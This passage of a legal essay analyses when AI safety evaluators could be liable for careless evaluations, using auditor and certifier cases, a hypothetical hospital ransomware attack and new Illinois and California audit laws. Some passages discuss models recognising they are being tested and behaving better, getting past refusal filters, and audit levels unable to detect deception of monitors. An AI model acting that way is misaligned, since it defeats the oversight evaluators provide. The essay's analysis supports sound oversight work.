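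The California Supreme Court reversed the award. It held that an auditor owes a general duty of care only to its client, but that people covered by section 552 can sue over a negligent misrepresentation and a wider group can sue over fraud. The court thought it unfair to make the auditor pay for a whole business failure. It also reasoned that investors can pay for their own investigation, a point it later repeated in Beacon.

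That last argument is weaker for AI. An investor can't test an unreleased model, and even a released one may take specialists weeks to examine. But a large investor can still refuse to invest until the evaluator addresses a report to it, and a court following Bily would ask why the investor hadn't done so.

Section 552 covers only information given in the course of a business or profession, or in a transaction in which the provider has a financial interest. Under the official comments, information given in the course of someone's profession normally meets this requirement, even if nobody paid for it. A nonprofit evaluator such as METR, which runs on donations, would therefore be unwise to count on arguing that section 552 doesn't cover it.

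### What the report was for

English courts consider a report's purpose when deciding who may rely on it. In Caparo v Dickman (1990), Caparo had taken over Fidelity, an electronics manufacturer whose accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million. Caparo sued the auditors, alleging that Fidelity had really lost more than £400,000. The House of Lords rejected the claim, even though Caparo already owned some Fidelity shares when it bought more. Company law requires an audit so that shareholders can supervise the managers as a group, and the auditors had not prepared theirs to help anyone decide whether to buy shares.

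An evaluator could make a similar argument if it wrote its report to help a developer's board decide whether to release a model. But it could lose that protection in a single conversation. In ADT v BDO Binder Hamlyn (1995), an audit partner met a company about to make a takeover bid and confirmed that he stood by the target's accounts. The High Court held that his firm had assumed responsibility to the bidder and awarded £65 million plus interest. An evaluator that joins a developer's call with investors and says that its summary "still holds" would be taking the same risk.

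A disclaimer can help protect an evaluator from liability to investors and customers who rely on its report. In Hedley Byrne v Heller (1963), an advertising agency lost money after a bank gave a careless reference for one of the agency's customers. The House of Lords accepted that a careless statement could create liability for purely financial loss, but the bank won because it had given the reference "without responsibility". English law now requires many such disclaimers to be reasonable.

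### The AAA notes in Australia

The rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) had no dealings with the Australian councils that sued it. In 2006 the bank ABN AMRO created a complicated investment whose returns depended on the creditworthiness of large companies, and paid S&P to rate it. S&P gave the investment its highest rating, AAA. Councils in New South Wales bought it through a financial services company and lost about 90% of their money within two years.

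In ABN AMRO v Bathurst Regional Council (2014), an Australian federal appeals court held that S&P owed a duty of care to the councils that had invested. S&P knew that ABN AMRO wanted the rating to show to investors. The councils could not realistically check the rating without S&P's kind of expertise and modeling. S&P was also careless because it took a crucial market volatility figure from ABN AMRO without calculating it independently.

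The court answered Cardozo's concern by pointing out that only people who bought the notes could claim, and that they could not lose more than they had invested. S&P therefore faced a limited class of claimants and a limited amount of liability, even though it did not know the buyers' names. Its warnings that a rating was only an opinion did not defeat the claim.

This reasoning would fit a rating of one AI model commissioned for one sale of bonds or shares. It would fit a general summary badly, because thousands of businesses might use the same model for different things and lose different amounts. American and English courts don't have to follow the decision, but a California appeals court reached a similar result in the same year. It let the state pension fund CalPERS pursue claims against S&P and Moody's over their ratings of three investment vehicles that were open only to a restricted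 group of investors. S&P later settled for $125 million and Moody's for $130 million.

### Experts in a share offering

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 largely avoids these arguments over duty. A company that sells shares to the American public must file a registration statement describing its business and risks. If the statement contains a material falsehood or a misleading omission when it takes effect, people who bought the registered shares can sue the company, its directors, the banks that sold the shares, and certain experts. The buyers usually don't have to prove that they read the statement.

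The experts include accountants, engineers, appraisers and anyone else "whose profession gives authority to a statement". An AI evaluator could qualify, although its profession has no license. It is liable only if it consented to being named as having prepared or certified part of the registration statement, or a report used with it, and only for that part or report. The company must file the written consent. SEC rules generally require consent if the company quotes or summarizes a report as an expert's, but not if it only mentions that it hires outside testers.

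An expert can escape liability through due diligence, but it bears the burden of proving that it investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe that its part was true when the statement took effect. In Escott v. BarChris (1968), a case about a builder of bowling alleys, the auditors failed to prove this. They had given the final review to an employee who was not yet a certified accountant and had never worked on a bowling company. He spent 20½ hours on it and, in the judge's view, accepted "glib answers" too easily. An evaluator would make an equivalent mistake if it finished its tests in June and let the company use the results in a November offering without asking what had changed in the model.

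### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, shows how much money could depend on a consent. The statement took effect on November 18, and Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each the same day, for a total of about $81.3 billion. Section 11 damages can't exceed the offering price. If the shares were worth $60 when investors sued, the loss would be $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion if every buyer could claim. A defendant can reduce the damages by proving that something other than the false statement caused part of the fall, but even 1% of $22.5 billion would be $225 million.

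Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as committing Anthropic to embedded evaluators but leaving its other proposals for slowing AI development to the industry as a whole. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes a risk warning from a draft of the prospectus that models' possible awareness of being evaluated "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". The public version adds that "there can be no assurance" that the company's efforts to reduce risk will succeed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

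In those passages, Anthropic describes its own plans and doubts. None presents an outsider's findings as expert authority, so the passages alone would not require an evaluator's consent. An investor who wanted to sue METR as an expert would need to find its written consent among the exhibits, where companies file their accountants' consents. METR would have had little reason to sign one, since it isn't paid for the work and could become liable for part of a multibillion-dollar claim.

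METR published findings about Anthropic during the offering. On November 2, Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The filing now warned that the company "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up progress, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Three days later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

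Suppose someone bought shares because of that estimate, and the estimate turned out to be careless. A court applying Caparo or section 552 would probably conclude that METR had not written the report to guide share purchases. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that METR had "complete independence" in reaching its conclusions and that the work was valuable because outside observers and policymakers struggle to see how fast AI is advancing. The buyer would have a better argument if METR had let the banks selling the shares give the report to investors.

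McCandlish also acknowledged that Anthropic had "redacted a lot", which makes METR's work harder to check. An evaluator in that position should say publicly that material is missing, as METR did, so readers don't mistake an edited report for a complete one.

### When an opinion misleads

Evaluators usually state their findings as opinions, writing that they "believe" safeguards are adequate or "assess" a risk as low. In Omnicare v. Laborers District Council (2015), the US Supreme Court explained when a statement of opinion can violate section 11. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal. The government later sued Omnicare over alleged kickbacks, and investors said the statement had been false.

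The court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can contain a false statement of fact, and it can mislead by leaving out how the speaker formed it. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but has not consulted a lawyer. Investors would reasonably assume that the company had made some serious legal inquiry, but not that every employee agreed, so it need not mention one junior lawyer's doubts.

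Suppose the hospital evaluator had written, "We believe the model does not give reliable help with cyberattacks." Readers would expect the evaluator to have tested the version about to go on sale and to have tried reasonably hard to get past the safeguards. If it had tested only the old refusal rule, the sentence could mislead them even though the evaluator believed it. If one of its six testers had thought the result slightly too favorable, the evaluator could probably leave that out.

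Omnicare interprets section 11, but lower courts have also applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5. A claimant under that rule must still prove intent to deceive, though most courts also accept extreme recklessness. The claimant must also show that the evaluator "made" the statement under Janus, as the hospital evaluator did by publishing its own summary.

### Four ways to publish the same finding

The same finding can carry very different risks depending on how the evaluator releases it.

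| Form | Who is most likely to be entitled to rely on it | Main risk for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | The developer, and anyone the evaluator agrees may see it | The developer passes it to a lender or buyer with the evaluator's knowledge |
| Summary in a system card | Usually nobody in particular | The summary leaves out the limits, or the developer reuses it to raise money |
| Public grade | Usually nobody in particular | The evaluator misdescribes its method or hides a conflict of interest |
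| Certificate used in marketing | Customers the certificate was meant to persuade | The certificate outlives the facts, or nobody did the work behind it |

A private report is easiest to control, because the evaluator can name the people who may rely on it and require anyone else to sign a letter first. Accountants do this routinely. The protection weakens if the evaluator says nothing when it knows the developer is sending the report to other people.

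The developer publishes the system card and chooses its wording, so an evaluator should ask to approve any summary of its work. But approving a summary makes it harder to disown. The evaluator should also insist that the version tested and the main exclusions appear beside the conclusion.

Public grades often come from organizations that the developer didn't hire. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gives AI companies letter grades for their safety practices in its AI Safety Index. An investor who bought shares because the developer got a B would have trouble showing that the institute meant to guide that purchase. If the developer had hired the institute to grade it and had included the B in an offer to a dozen investors, the facts would be much more like those in Bathurst.

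A certificate carries the most risk because it is meant to persuade people who can't check the product. If the hospital developer had shown one to a particular software company to win its business, and the evaluator had known this, the company could probably sue under section 552. A customer that only saw a badge on the developer's website would probably have to rely on deception law.

### False claims by certifiers

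In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It does not have to prove that the speaker meant to deceive or that a particular customer relied on the claim. Private claimants can't sue under the FTC Act, but many state consumer laws let buyers sue over similar conduct.

The FTC has used this power against certifiers. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and said it rechecked the sites every year. According to the FTC, TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of these reviews between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed in 2014 to pay $200,000. The agency also objected that TRUSTe kept recertifying websites that called it a nonprofit after it had become a for-profit company in 2008. The false statement appeared on its customers' pages, but TRUSTe had supplied the original wording.

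An evaluator could repeat that mistake by renewing a developer's certificate while the developer's website still applied last year's conclusion to a new model. The evaluator's contract should let it demand corrections and withdraw permission to use its name.

Tested Green's conduct was worse. It sold environmental certifications for between $189.95 and $549.95, and the FTC alleged in 2011 that it had never tested any of the companies it certified. Delve faces similar allegations that it wrote auditors' conclusions before seeing evidence. If claimants prove them, Cardozo's limits on negligence will do little to protect Delve, because he still allowed people outside the contract to sue certifiers for fraud.

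The FTC Act generally doesn't cover genuine nonprofits, so the agency would have more power over Accenture than over METR. State attorneys general can often pursue both. Under the FTC's endorsement guidance, advertisers should disclose a financial connection with an endorser if the audience wouldn't expect it and it would affect the weight they gave the endorsement. If the hospital developer advertised its model as "independently tested", it should consider disclosing both the fee and the evaluator's part in designing the filter. Customers might expect the fee, but few would guess that the evaluator was judging its own proposal.

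## Judging whether the evaluation was careless and whether it mattered

An evaluator can miss a danger without being careless. A competent tester can attack a model for three weeks and never try the trick that a criminal stumbles on four months later. So even a claimant to whom the evaluator owed a duty has to show that a reasonably careful evaluator, working at the same time and on the same terms, would have done better. The claimant then has to show that better work would have prevented the harm to the hospital.

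### The standard for a young profession

In an ordinary American negligence case, jurors ask what a reasonable person would have done, and they can mostly rely on common sense. But under section 299A of the Restatement (Second), someone who practices a profession or trade must have the skill and knowledge that its members normally have, unless they have claimed to have more or less. The claimant usually needs an expert from the field to explain what that skill and knowledge are.

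AI evaluation may not be a profession in the strict sense. In Chase Scientific Research v. NIA Group (2001), New York's highest court had to decide whether insurance brokers were professionals for the purpose of a filing deadline. The court looked for long formal training, a license, a code of conduct and a system of discipline, and decided that brokers did not qualify. AI evaluators are not licensed either. A federal judge in New Jersey also rejected the idea of "computer malpractice" in Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register (1979), reasoning that technical complexity does not automatically justify heavier liability.

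Whether evaluation is called a profession or a trade may not matter much in practice. Section 299A covers both, and jurors would need an expert either way to tell them whether 50 attempts to get past a filter were enough. They would not need an expert to understand that the evaluator had tested the wrong version of the model. Finding an impartial expert could be difficult because the field is small and many of the people qualified to testify work for developers or the defendant's competitors.

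The evaluator will want to show that it worked the way other evaluators do. In medicine, that has traditionally been close to a complete defense, but in other fields American courts mostly treat custom only as evidence of what care was reasonable. English law applies a rule similar to the medical one to professionals generally. Under Bolam (1957), they are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of colleagues accepts, although the House of Lords added in Bolitho (1997) that the practice must stand up to logical analysis.

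The T.J. Hooper (1932) is the classic authority that following industry custom does not always excuse carelessness. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank the barges off New Jersey. Other tugs on the route had heard a storm warning on the radio and taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers. Few tug owners supplied them at the time, though a decent set was cheap. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable, writing that a whole industry may lag behind and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

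An AI evaluator's equivalent of the radio might be a short retest of the version the developer is about to release. Hand later offered a rough way to judge such precautions in United States v. Carroll Towing (1947). Leaving one out is careless if its cost is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. The hospital evaluator charged $450,000 for 15 working days, or $30,000 a day, so a two-day retest would have cost about $60,000. The attack cost $40 million. On those figures, the retest was worth doing if it would have reduced the chance of such an attack by more than 0.15 percentage points. Nobody can measure a probability that precisely, and jurors rarely do this arithmetic, but the evaluator would find it hard to argue that two more days were too expensive.

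### Published yardsticks

Lawyers on both sides will look for a written standard, and several now exist. AEF-1, from a group of evaluation organizations called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation's independence, access and transparency. It would help a claimant show that an evaluator had accepted terms it should have refused, but would be less useful for deciding whether the evaluator had tried enough attacks.

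In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), a network of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, issued guidance for third-party evaluators. It was the network's first best-practice document, according to AISI. A court should not hold a 2025 evaluation to this later guidance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has described how its member companies use outside assessments. That is good evidence of what developers ask for, but a court following The T.J. Hooper would not let developers, who are the evaluators' clients, set the standard by themselves.

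*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal. It describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The paper's cost figures are its own rough estimates.

| Level | Access | Duration | Cost | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of the model through an API (the connection that outside software uses), and a little internal information | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to draw out; deliberate concealment |
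| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's internals, test logs, safety documents and staff interviews | Months | $1 million or more | Sloppy safety work; cherry-picked test results | Problems in systems the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Everything about all models, and authority to examine any decision | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
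| AAL-4, very high | All of that, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

When the paper appeared in January 2026, only AAL-1 was achievable. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026 and thought the two highest levels would need heavy investment first.

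The hospital evaluator's three weeks and $450,000 put it at AAL-1. The patients' lawyers would point out that the paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and that its authors include people from METR, Apollo, Transluce and UL Solutions, the company that grew out of the laboratory in the Hempstead case. The evaluator would reply that a goal is not a custom, and that the paper expressly does not commit its authors or their employers to every claim in it.

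The evaluator should win that argument, because a client is free to buy a limited review. But the evaluator still has to do the limited review competently, and it must not let readers think the review was deeper than it was. Kalkar and colleagues note reports that developers have demanded very fast results. An evaluator that agrees to an impossible deadline can't later use the deadline to excuse a confident conclusion.

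### What the conclusion promises

Brundage and colleagues also wrote a sample conclusion for each level. Their AAL-1 example describes a three-week evaluation using API access and reports "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". The hospital evaluator's summary is almost the same, but it leaves out the length of the evaluation, the type of access and the word "novel".

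Each omission broadens what the evaluator promises. Stating that testing lasted three weeks keeps readers from assuming it lasted much longer. Omitting "novel" matters even more, because most criminals reuse methods that already work. If the model helped the attacker with a familiar kind of ransomware, the sample sentence would still be true, but the hospital evaluator's summary might be false. The word "reliably" makes both statements somewhat easier to defend. A model that produces working ransomware once in 200 attempts arguably does not give reliable help, although a patient attacker needs only one success.

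The AAL-2 example is more cautious in a different way. The auditors report that they reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. They don't say that the model is safe, and their statement would still be correct if the procedure was a bad one.

METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how an evaluator can do this with a real client. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody had intended. It states that the review was "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. It also discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that Anthropic's feedback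 led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models had limited abilities. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An investor who quoted only that guess would be misusing the review. It would be hard to argue that METR had promised more than a judgment on the document it had read.

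The veto is the weak point because if a developer can block any review it dislikes, the public may see only the favorable ones, even if every word in them is honest. Telling readers about the veto lets them allow for this. For its next review, METR had the right to say whether any redactions affected its findings. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

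METR (2026) had also reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. When METR updated that review, it also published the original and listed the differences. A court would see that record as a sign of care. If an evaluator quietly replaces its findings, people may suspect that its client asked it to.

### Mistakes that would look careless

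Evaluators can put too little effort into finding out what a model can do. Suppose one in every hundred independent attempts gets past the hospital model's filter. An evaluator that makes 50 attempts has a 61% chance of seeing no success at all (0.99^50). With 300 attempts, the chance falls to about 5%. A report of "no evidence" therefore means very little unless the reader knows how hard the evaluator looked.

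The kind of attempt matters too. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, by Ryan, summarizes advice on designing safety tests that Anthropic published in November 2026. Anthropic recommends testing long conversations, because people extract harmful information gradually and a model that refuses the first message may comply by the fifth. It also recommends checking automated graders against human experts and reporting statistical uncertainty. An evaluator that sent the hospital model only single questions after that advice appeared would need to justify that choice.

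The same advice would also help the hospital evaluator show that replacing the blanket rule was a reasonable idea. According to Ryan, Anthropic thinks that a flat refusal is rarely the right response to a sensitive request in biology or cybersecurity, and that models should help with legitimate work while holding back details that attackers could use. The patients would have a stronger case against how the evaluator designed and tested the narrower filter.

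Testing a version other than the one released is probably the easiest mistake to prove. Brundage and colleagues call one form of it configuration drift. The underlying model stays the same, but someone relaxes a filter's threshold, connects a new tool or changes which requests go to which model, and the old results no longer describe the product. If the hospital evaluator ran its tests under the old refusal rule, it can't claim that the developer changed the model without its knowledge, because it recommended the change. An evaluator that had tested the final version and identified that version in its summary would have a good defense if the developer later loosened the filter without telling it.

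A related mistake is to test one part of a system and draw a conclusion about the whole. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may carry it out when software splits the request into small steps and sends them one at a time. The evaluator should say which arrangements it tested, though it need not test every possible one.

Models also sometimes recognize they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this may happen more often than the company believes. Because the problem is well known, a careful evaluator would search its logs for signs of it. Suppose the hospital model refused 90 requests during testing, and in 35 of them its written reasoning mentioned that the request looked like an evaluation. The evaluator could rerun those 35 requests in a more realistic setting or disclose the figure. Counting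 all 90 as ordinary refusals would look careless. Missing the problem would be much easier to excuse if the model's written reasoning never mentioned being tested.

An evaluator can breach its duty by overstating its results in a summary, even if the testing was competent. The testers may have written a careful 60-page report that states every limit, which someone in communications then cut to two sentences that leave the limits out. Strangers rely on the summary, so the evaluator should have the testers approve it.

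### Commercial pressure at Brumadinho

In January 2019, a mining waste dam owned by the mining company Vale collapsed at Brumadinho, Brazil, and killed 272 people, including two unborn babies, according to ECCHR's *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026). Four months before the collapse, a Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD had certified that the dam was stable. TÜV SÜD is a German certification company unconnected with the one in the breast implant cases.

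Engineers express a dam's stability as a factor of safety, its strength divided by the forces that could make it fail. At 1.0 the dam is on the edge of collapse. TÜV SÜD's staff calculated 1.09, when the recommended minimum was 1.3. In an email that came out after the disaster, one of its engineers predicted that the dam would fail the assessment and that Vale would, as always, pressure the firm and ask whether it would sign. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' human rights records, the staff switched to new and faulty calculation methods that let the dam pass instead of refusing to certify it.

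An AI evaluator could do the same thing without changing any test results. Suppose the hospital evaluator and the developer agreed that the filter should let through no more than five of 100 attacks, but the filter lets through 12. With the launch due on Monday, the evaluator decides that eight of the 12 answers were only "partial help" and reports four failures. The evaluator might be right, since automated graders do make mistakes. But a court would want to know why nobody had questioned the grading until the model failed, and whether the evaluator had applied the new definition of failure to the other tests too. The evaluator's safest course is to publish both the original count and the revised one.

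TÜV SÜD has not accepted responsibility, and nearly eight years after the collapse no court has issued a final ruling on whether it is liable. The municipality of Brumadinho and six relatives of one victim sued the German parent company in Munich in October 2019, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Their law firm, Pogust Goodhead, says about 1,400 claimants are now seeking roughly €600 million (*Brumadinho case advances in Germany as court hearing scheduled for May*, 2026). The court held three days of hearings in May 2026 and plans to take technical expert evidence and hear witnesses, according to the firm's *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026).

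Two criminal proceedings are also under way. Hearings in Brazil began on February 23, 2026 with 17 defendants and should continue into 2027, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* (2026). Munich prosecutors expect to finish a separate investigation by the end of 2026 or early 2027. The case is therefore a warning about how pressure can distort a safety judgment, but it does not yet set a precedent for what a certifier must pay for giving in to that pressure.

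### Whether careful work would have prevented the attack

The patients must show that the evaluator was careless and that, more likely than not, they would have escaped injury if it had done its job properly. The second point depends on what the evaluator would have found and what the developer would have done about it.

A court would compare the evaluator with a careful one, not a perfect one. If one attempt in 100 gets past the filter and a careful evaluator would have made 300 attempts, that evaluator would have had about a 95% chance of finding the flaw, and the patients would succeed on this point. If only 50 attempts were reasonable for a job of this size, the chance falls to 39%, and the patients would probably lose even if the actual evaluator was lazy and made only ten. American courts sometimes compensate people for losing a chance of less than 50%, but mostly in medical cases.

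The attacker's own prompts would be the best evidence, if investigators can recover them. The evaluator is more likely to be liable if the attacker used a simple rewording that any competent tester would have tried in the first week, and less likely if the attacker used a method that nobody had published at the time of the test. If the error was in the filter's design rather than the search for flaws, the patients would instead ask whether a competent design would have blocked those prompts.

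The court must also decide what the developer would have done if the evaluator had warned it. In The T.J. Hooper, the court had to decide whether the tug captains would have taken shelter if they had heard the forecast, and concluded that prudent captains would have. The developer's staff will probably testify that they would have delayed the release, because that makes the company look responsible and shifts blame to the evaluator. The developer's records may be more trustworthy. The patients' claim is strong if the developer had postponed two earlier models over similar findings. But if it had overruled its own security team every time a launch date was close, one more warning might have changed nothing, just as Arkansas Oak Flooring may have ignored the advice to install guardrails.

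Some American states presume that people would have followed a proper warning, but they developed that presumption for product warnings, and a judge might not extend it to advice that one company gives another. In some English claims for financial loss, Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons (1995) lets a claimant recover in proportion to the chance that a third party would have acted in the claimant's favor. The chance must be a real one. If the hospital could sue at all, and there was a 40% chance that the developer would have fixed the filter, the hospital might recover 40% of its financial loss. If the developer sued the evaluator, it would have to show that it would probably have acted differently with proper advice, because the rule doesn't cover a claimant's own conduct.

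Sometimes the developer already knew about the flaw the evaluator missed. Suppose its own engineers had found it the week before and the chief executive released the model anyway. The evaluator may have been careless, but the developer would have learned nothing new from a careful report. The patients would need to show that an outsider's warning would have influenced the developer more than its engineers' finding did, perhaps because the board would have seen it.

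The fix also has to be one that would have stopped this attack. A developer that learned of the flaw might have blocked only the exact prompt wording that exposed it and launched on time, and the attacker could have found another wording that worked. If a rival's model would have given the attacker the same help, the hospital would have suffered the attack anyway. The evaluator's lawyers would want to test the attacker's prompts on every comparable model available on the day of the attack.

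### The attacker's crime

The evaluator's last argument on causation is that the criminal who attacked the hospital should be held responsible. Courts often accept this argument when the crime was unrelated to what made the defendant careless, but they are much less likely to accept it when the defendant's job was to guard against that kind of crime. Under Section 449 of the Restatement (Second), if the chance of someone acting in a certain way is what makes the defendant negligent, that act does not excuse the defendant, even if it is a crime.

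In the English case Stansbie v Troman (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, although the owner had asked him to lock it. A thief walked in and stole jewelry and clothes, and the decorator had to pay for them. In Kush v. City of Buffalo (1983), New York's highest court held a school responsible after two student employees stole dangerous chemicals that later burned an eight-year-old. The school should have locked up the chemicals precisely because young people might take them.

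The hospital evaluator would prefer to cite Port Authority v. Arcadian (1999). The owner of the World Trade Center sued the manufacturers of fertilizer ingredients used in the 1993 bombing for not making their products harder to misuse. A federal appeals court ruled for the manufacturers, partly because the bombers had deliberately combined and altered products that were not dangerous explosives when sold. The evaluator could argue that the attacker similarly turned a general-purpose model into a weapon.

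The comparison with fertilizer makers favors the developer. Those companies sold a product to help crops grow, but the developer hired the evaluator specifically to find out whether criminals could use the model in cyberattacks. The evaluator has a better argument if the model played only a minor part in the attack, such as translating the ransom note.

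## What audit laws require, and whether an auditor may also advise

Courts usually decide what a careful evaluator should have done only after something has gone wrong. In 2026, Illinois and California passed laws that set some of the rules in advance, including rules on combining audits with advice. The laws don't give injured people a new right to sue an auditor or take away their existing rights. In a lawsuit, they would serve mostly as evidence of what an independent audit requires.

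### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to make developers of the most advanced models hire an independent auditor, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits don't start until January 1, 2028. The audit requirement applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

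The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The auditor checks every year whether the developer has complied. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on site. The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls, explain the audit's methods and disclose any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

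An auditor that signs such a report vouches for the developer's compliance, not the model's safety. A developer could follow a weak framework perfectly and get a clean report. If someone is later hurt, the auditor can argue, as Bureau Veritas did after Rana Plaza, that it agreed to examine only certain things. But the developer writes the public summary, and readers may take "passed its annual audit" to mean that the model is safe.

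The penalties, which fall on the developer alone, can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue for them. The act creates no private right of action, so a victim can't sue just because someone broke it. But it preserves duties and remedies under other laws, so a patient could still sue the auditor for negligence. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same bar on private suits. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, has no equivalent clause.

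The hospital attack would probably fall outside the Illinois act's definition of catastrophic risk, which has the same thresholds for injuries and damage as California's. A cyberattack also counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and in this case a criminal used the model to attack the hospital. An auditor that had checked only the developer's plans for catastrophes could fairly say it wasn't looking for ordinary crime.

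### Registered auditors in California

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 regulates the people who perform certain audits, and SB 813 sets up a voluntary higher tier for evaluators with proven expertise, called independent verification organizations (IVOs). Neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

AB 1405 applies to a "covered AI audit", which assesses the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct one. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the auditor to give the client a report that covers the scope, the results and the evidence for them. The report must also describe the audit's limits, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in the auditor's access. The auditor must sign a statement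 that it followed the law, and must keep its records for at least ten years.

Much of what AI evaluators do falls outside that definition. The hospital evaluator tested a model and advised on its safeguards, but nobody asked it to check compliance with state law, so it probably wouldn't need to register even in 2029. Its public summary left out how long it had tested and what access it had. The patients could still cite AB 1405 to show that lawmakers expect a careful auditor to disclose these details. The evaluator would answer that the rule covers a different kind of work and applies to a report to the client, not a public summary. A court might give the comparison little weight.

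SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria for designating IVOs. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may charge its clients market rates, but the fee may not depend on its findings. It must also reach conclusions and make recommendations free of the client's control. The agency must write procedures for suspending an IVO, taking into account problems such as conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and poor cybersecurity. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary.

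On September 18, after the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, Newsom ordered the agency to move faster. It now has until May 1, 2027 to publish the IVO criteria, which the law had required by January 2028. It must complete key work on the auditor registry by December 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The order doesn't change when unregistered audits become illegal, because the statute sets that date.

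Newsom also asked a panel of state officials and outside experts, which he announced on September 23, to consider tougher rules. These included an emergency shutoff for advanced models and independent monitors inside developers' offices, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The panel's recommendations were due on November 16. An IVO that tested the shutoff under a mandatory rule would be closer to a gatekeeper than today's evaluators are, especially if developers needed its approval to release a model.

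### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required a narrower kind of AI audit since 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must have had the tool audited for bias within the past year. It must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor's main task is to calculate and compare selection rates. If a tool selects 40 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants, the auditor divides the women's rate by the men's and reports a ratio of 0.75. The auditor makes similar comparisons by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of sex and race. The law sets no passing score, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although it may then face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

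The city's rules disqualify an auditor that helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. They also disqualify one that has an employment relationship with the employer or the tool's vendor during the audit, or a significant financial interest in either. The fines, from $500 to $1,500 per violation, are aimed at employers that fail to meet their obligations. The law does not separately provide for damages against auditors, but it does not prevent candidates from bringing other claims.

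Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the state's own auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. An auditor that did inadequate work in New York would have faced a greater risk of a lawsuit from a rejected candidate than of enforcement by the city.

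### Enron's auditor

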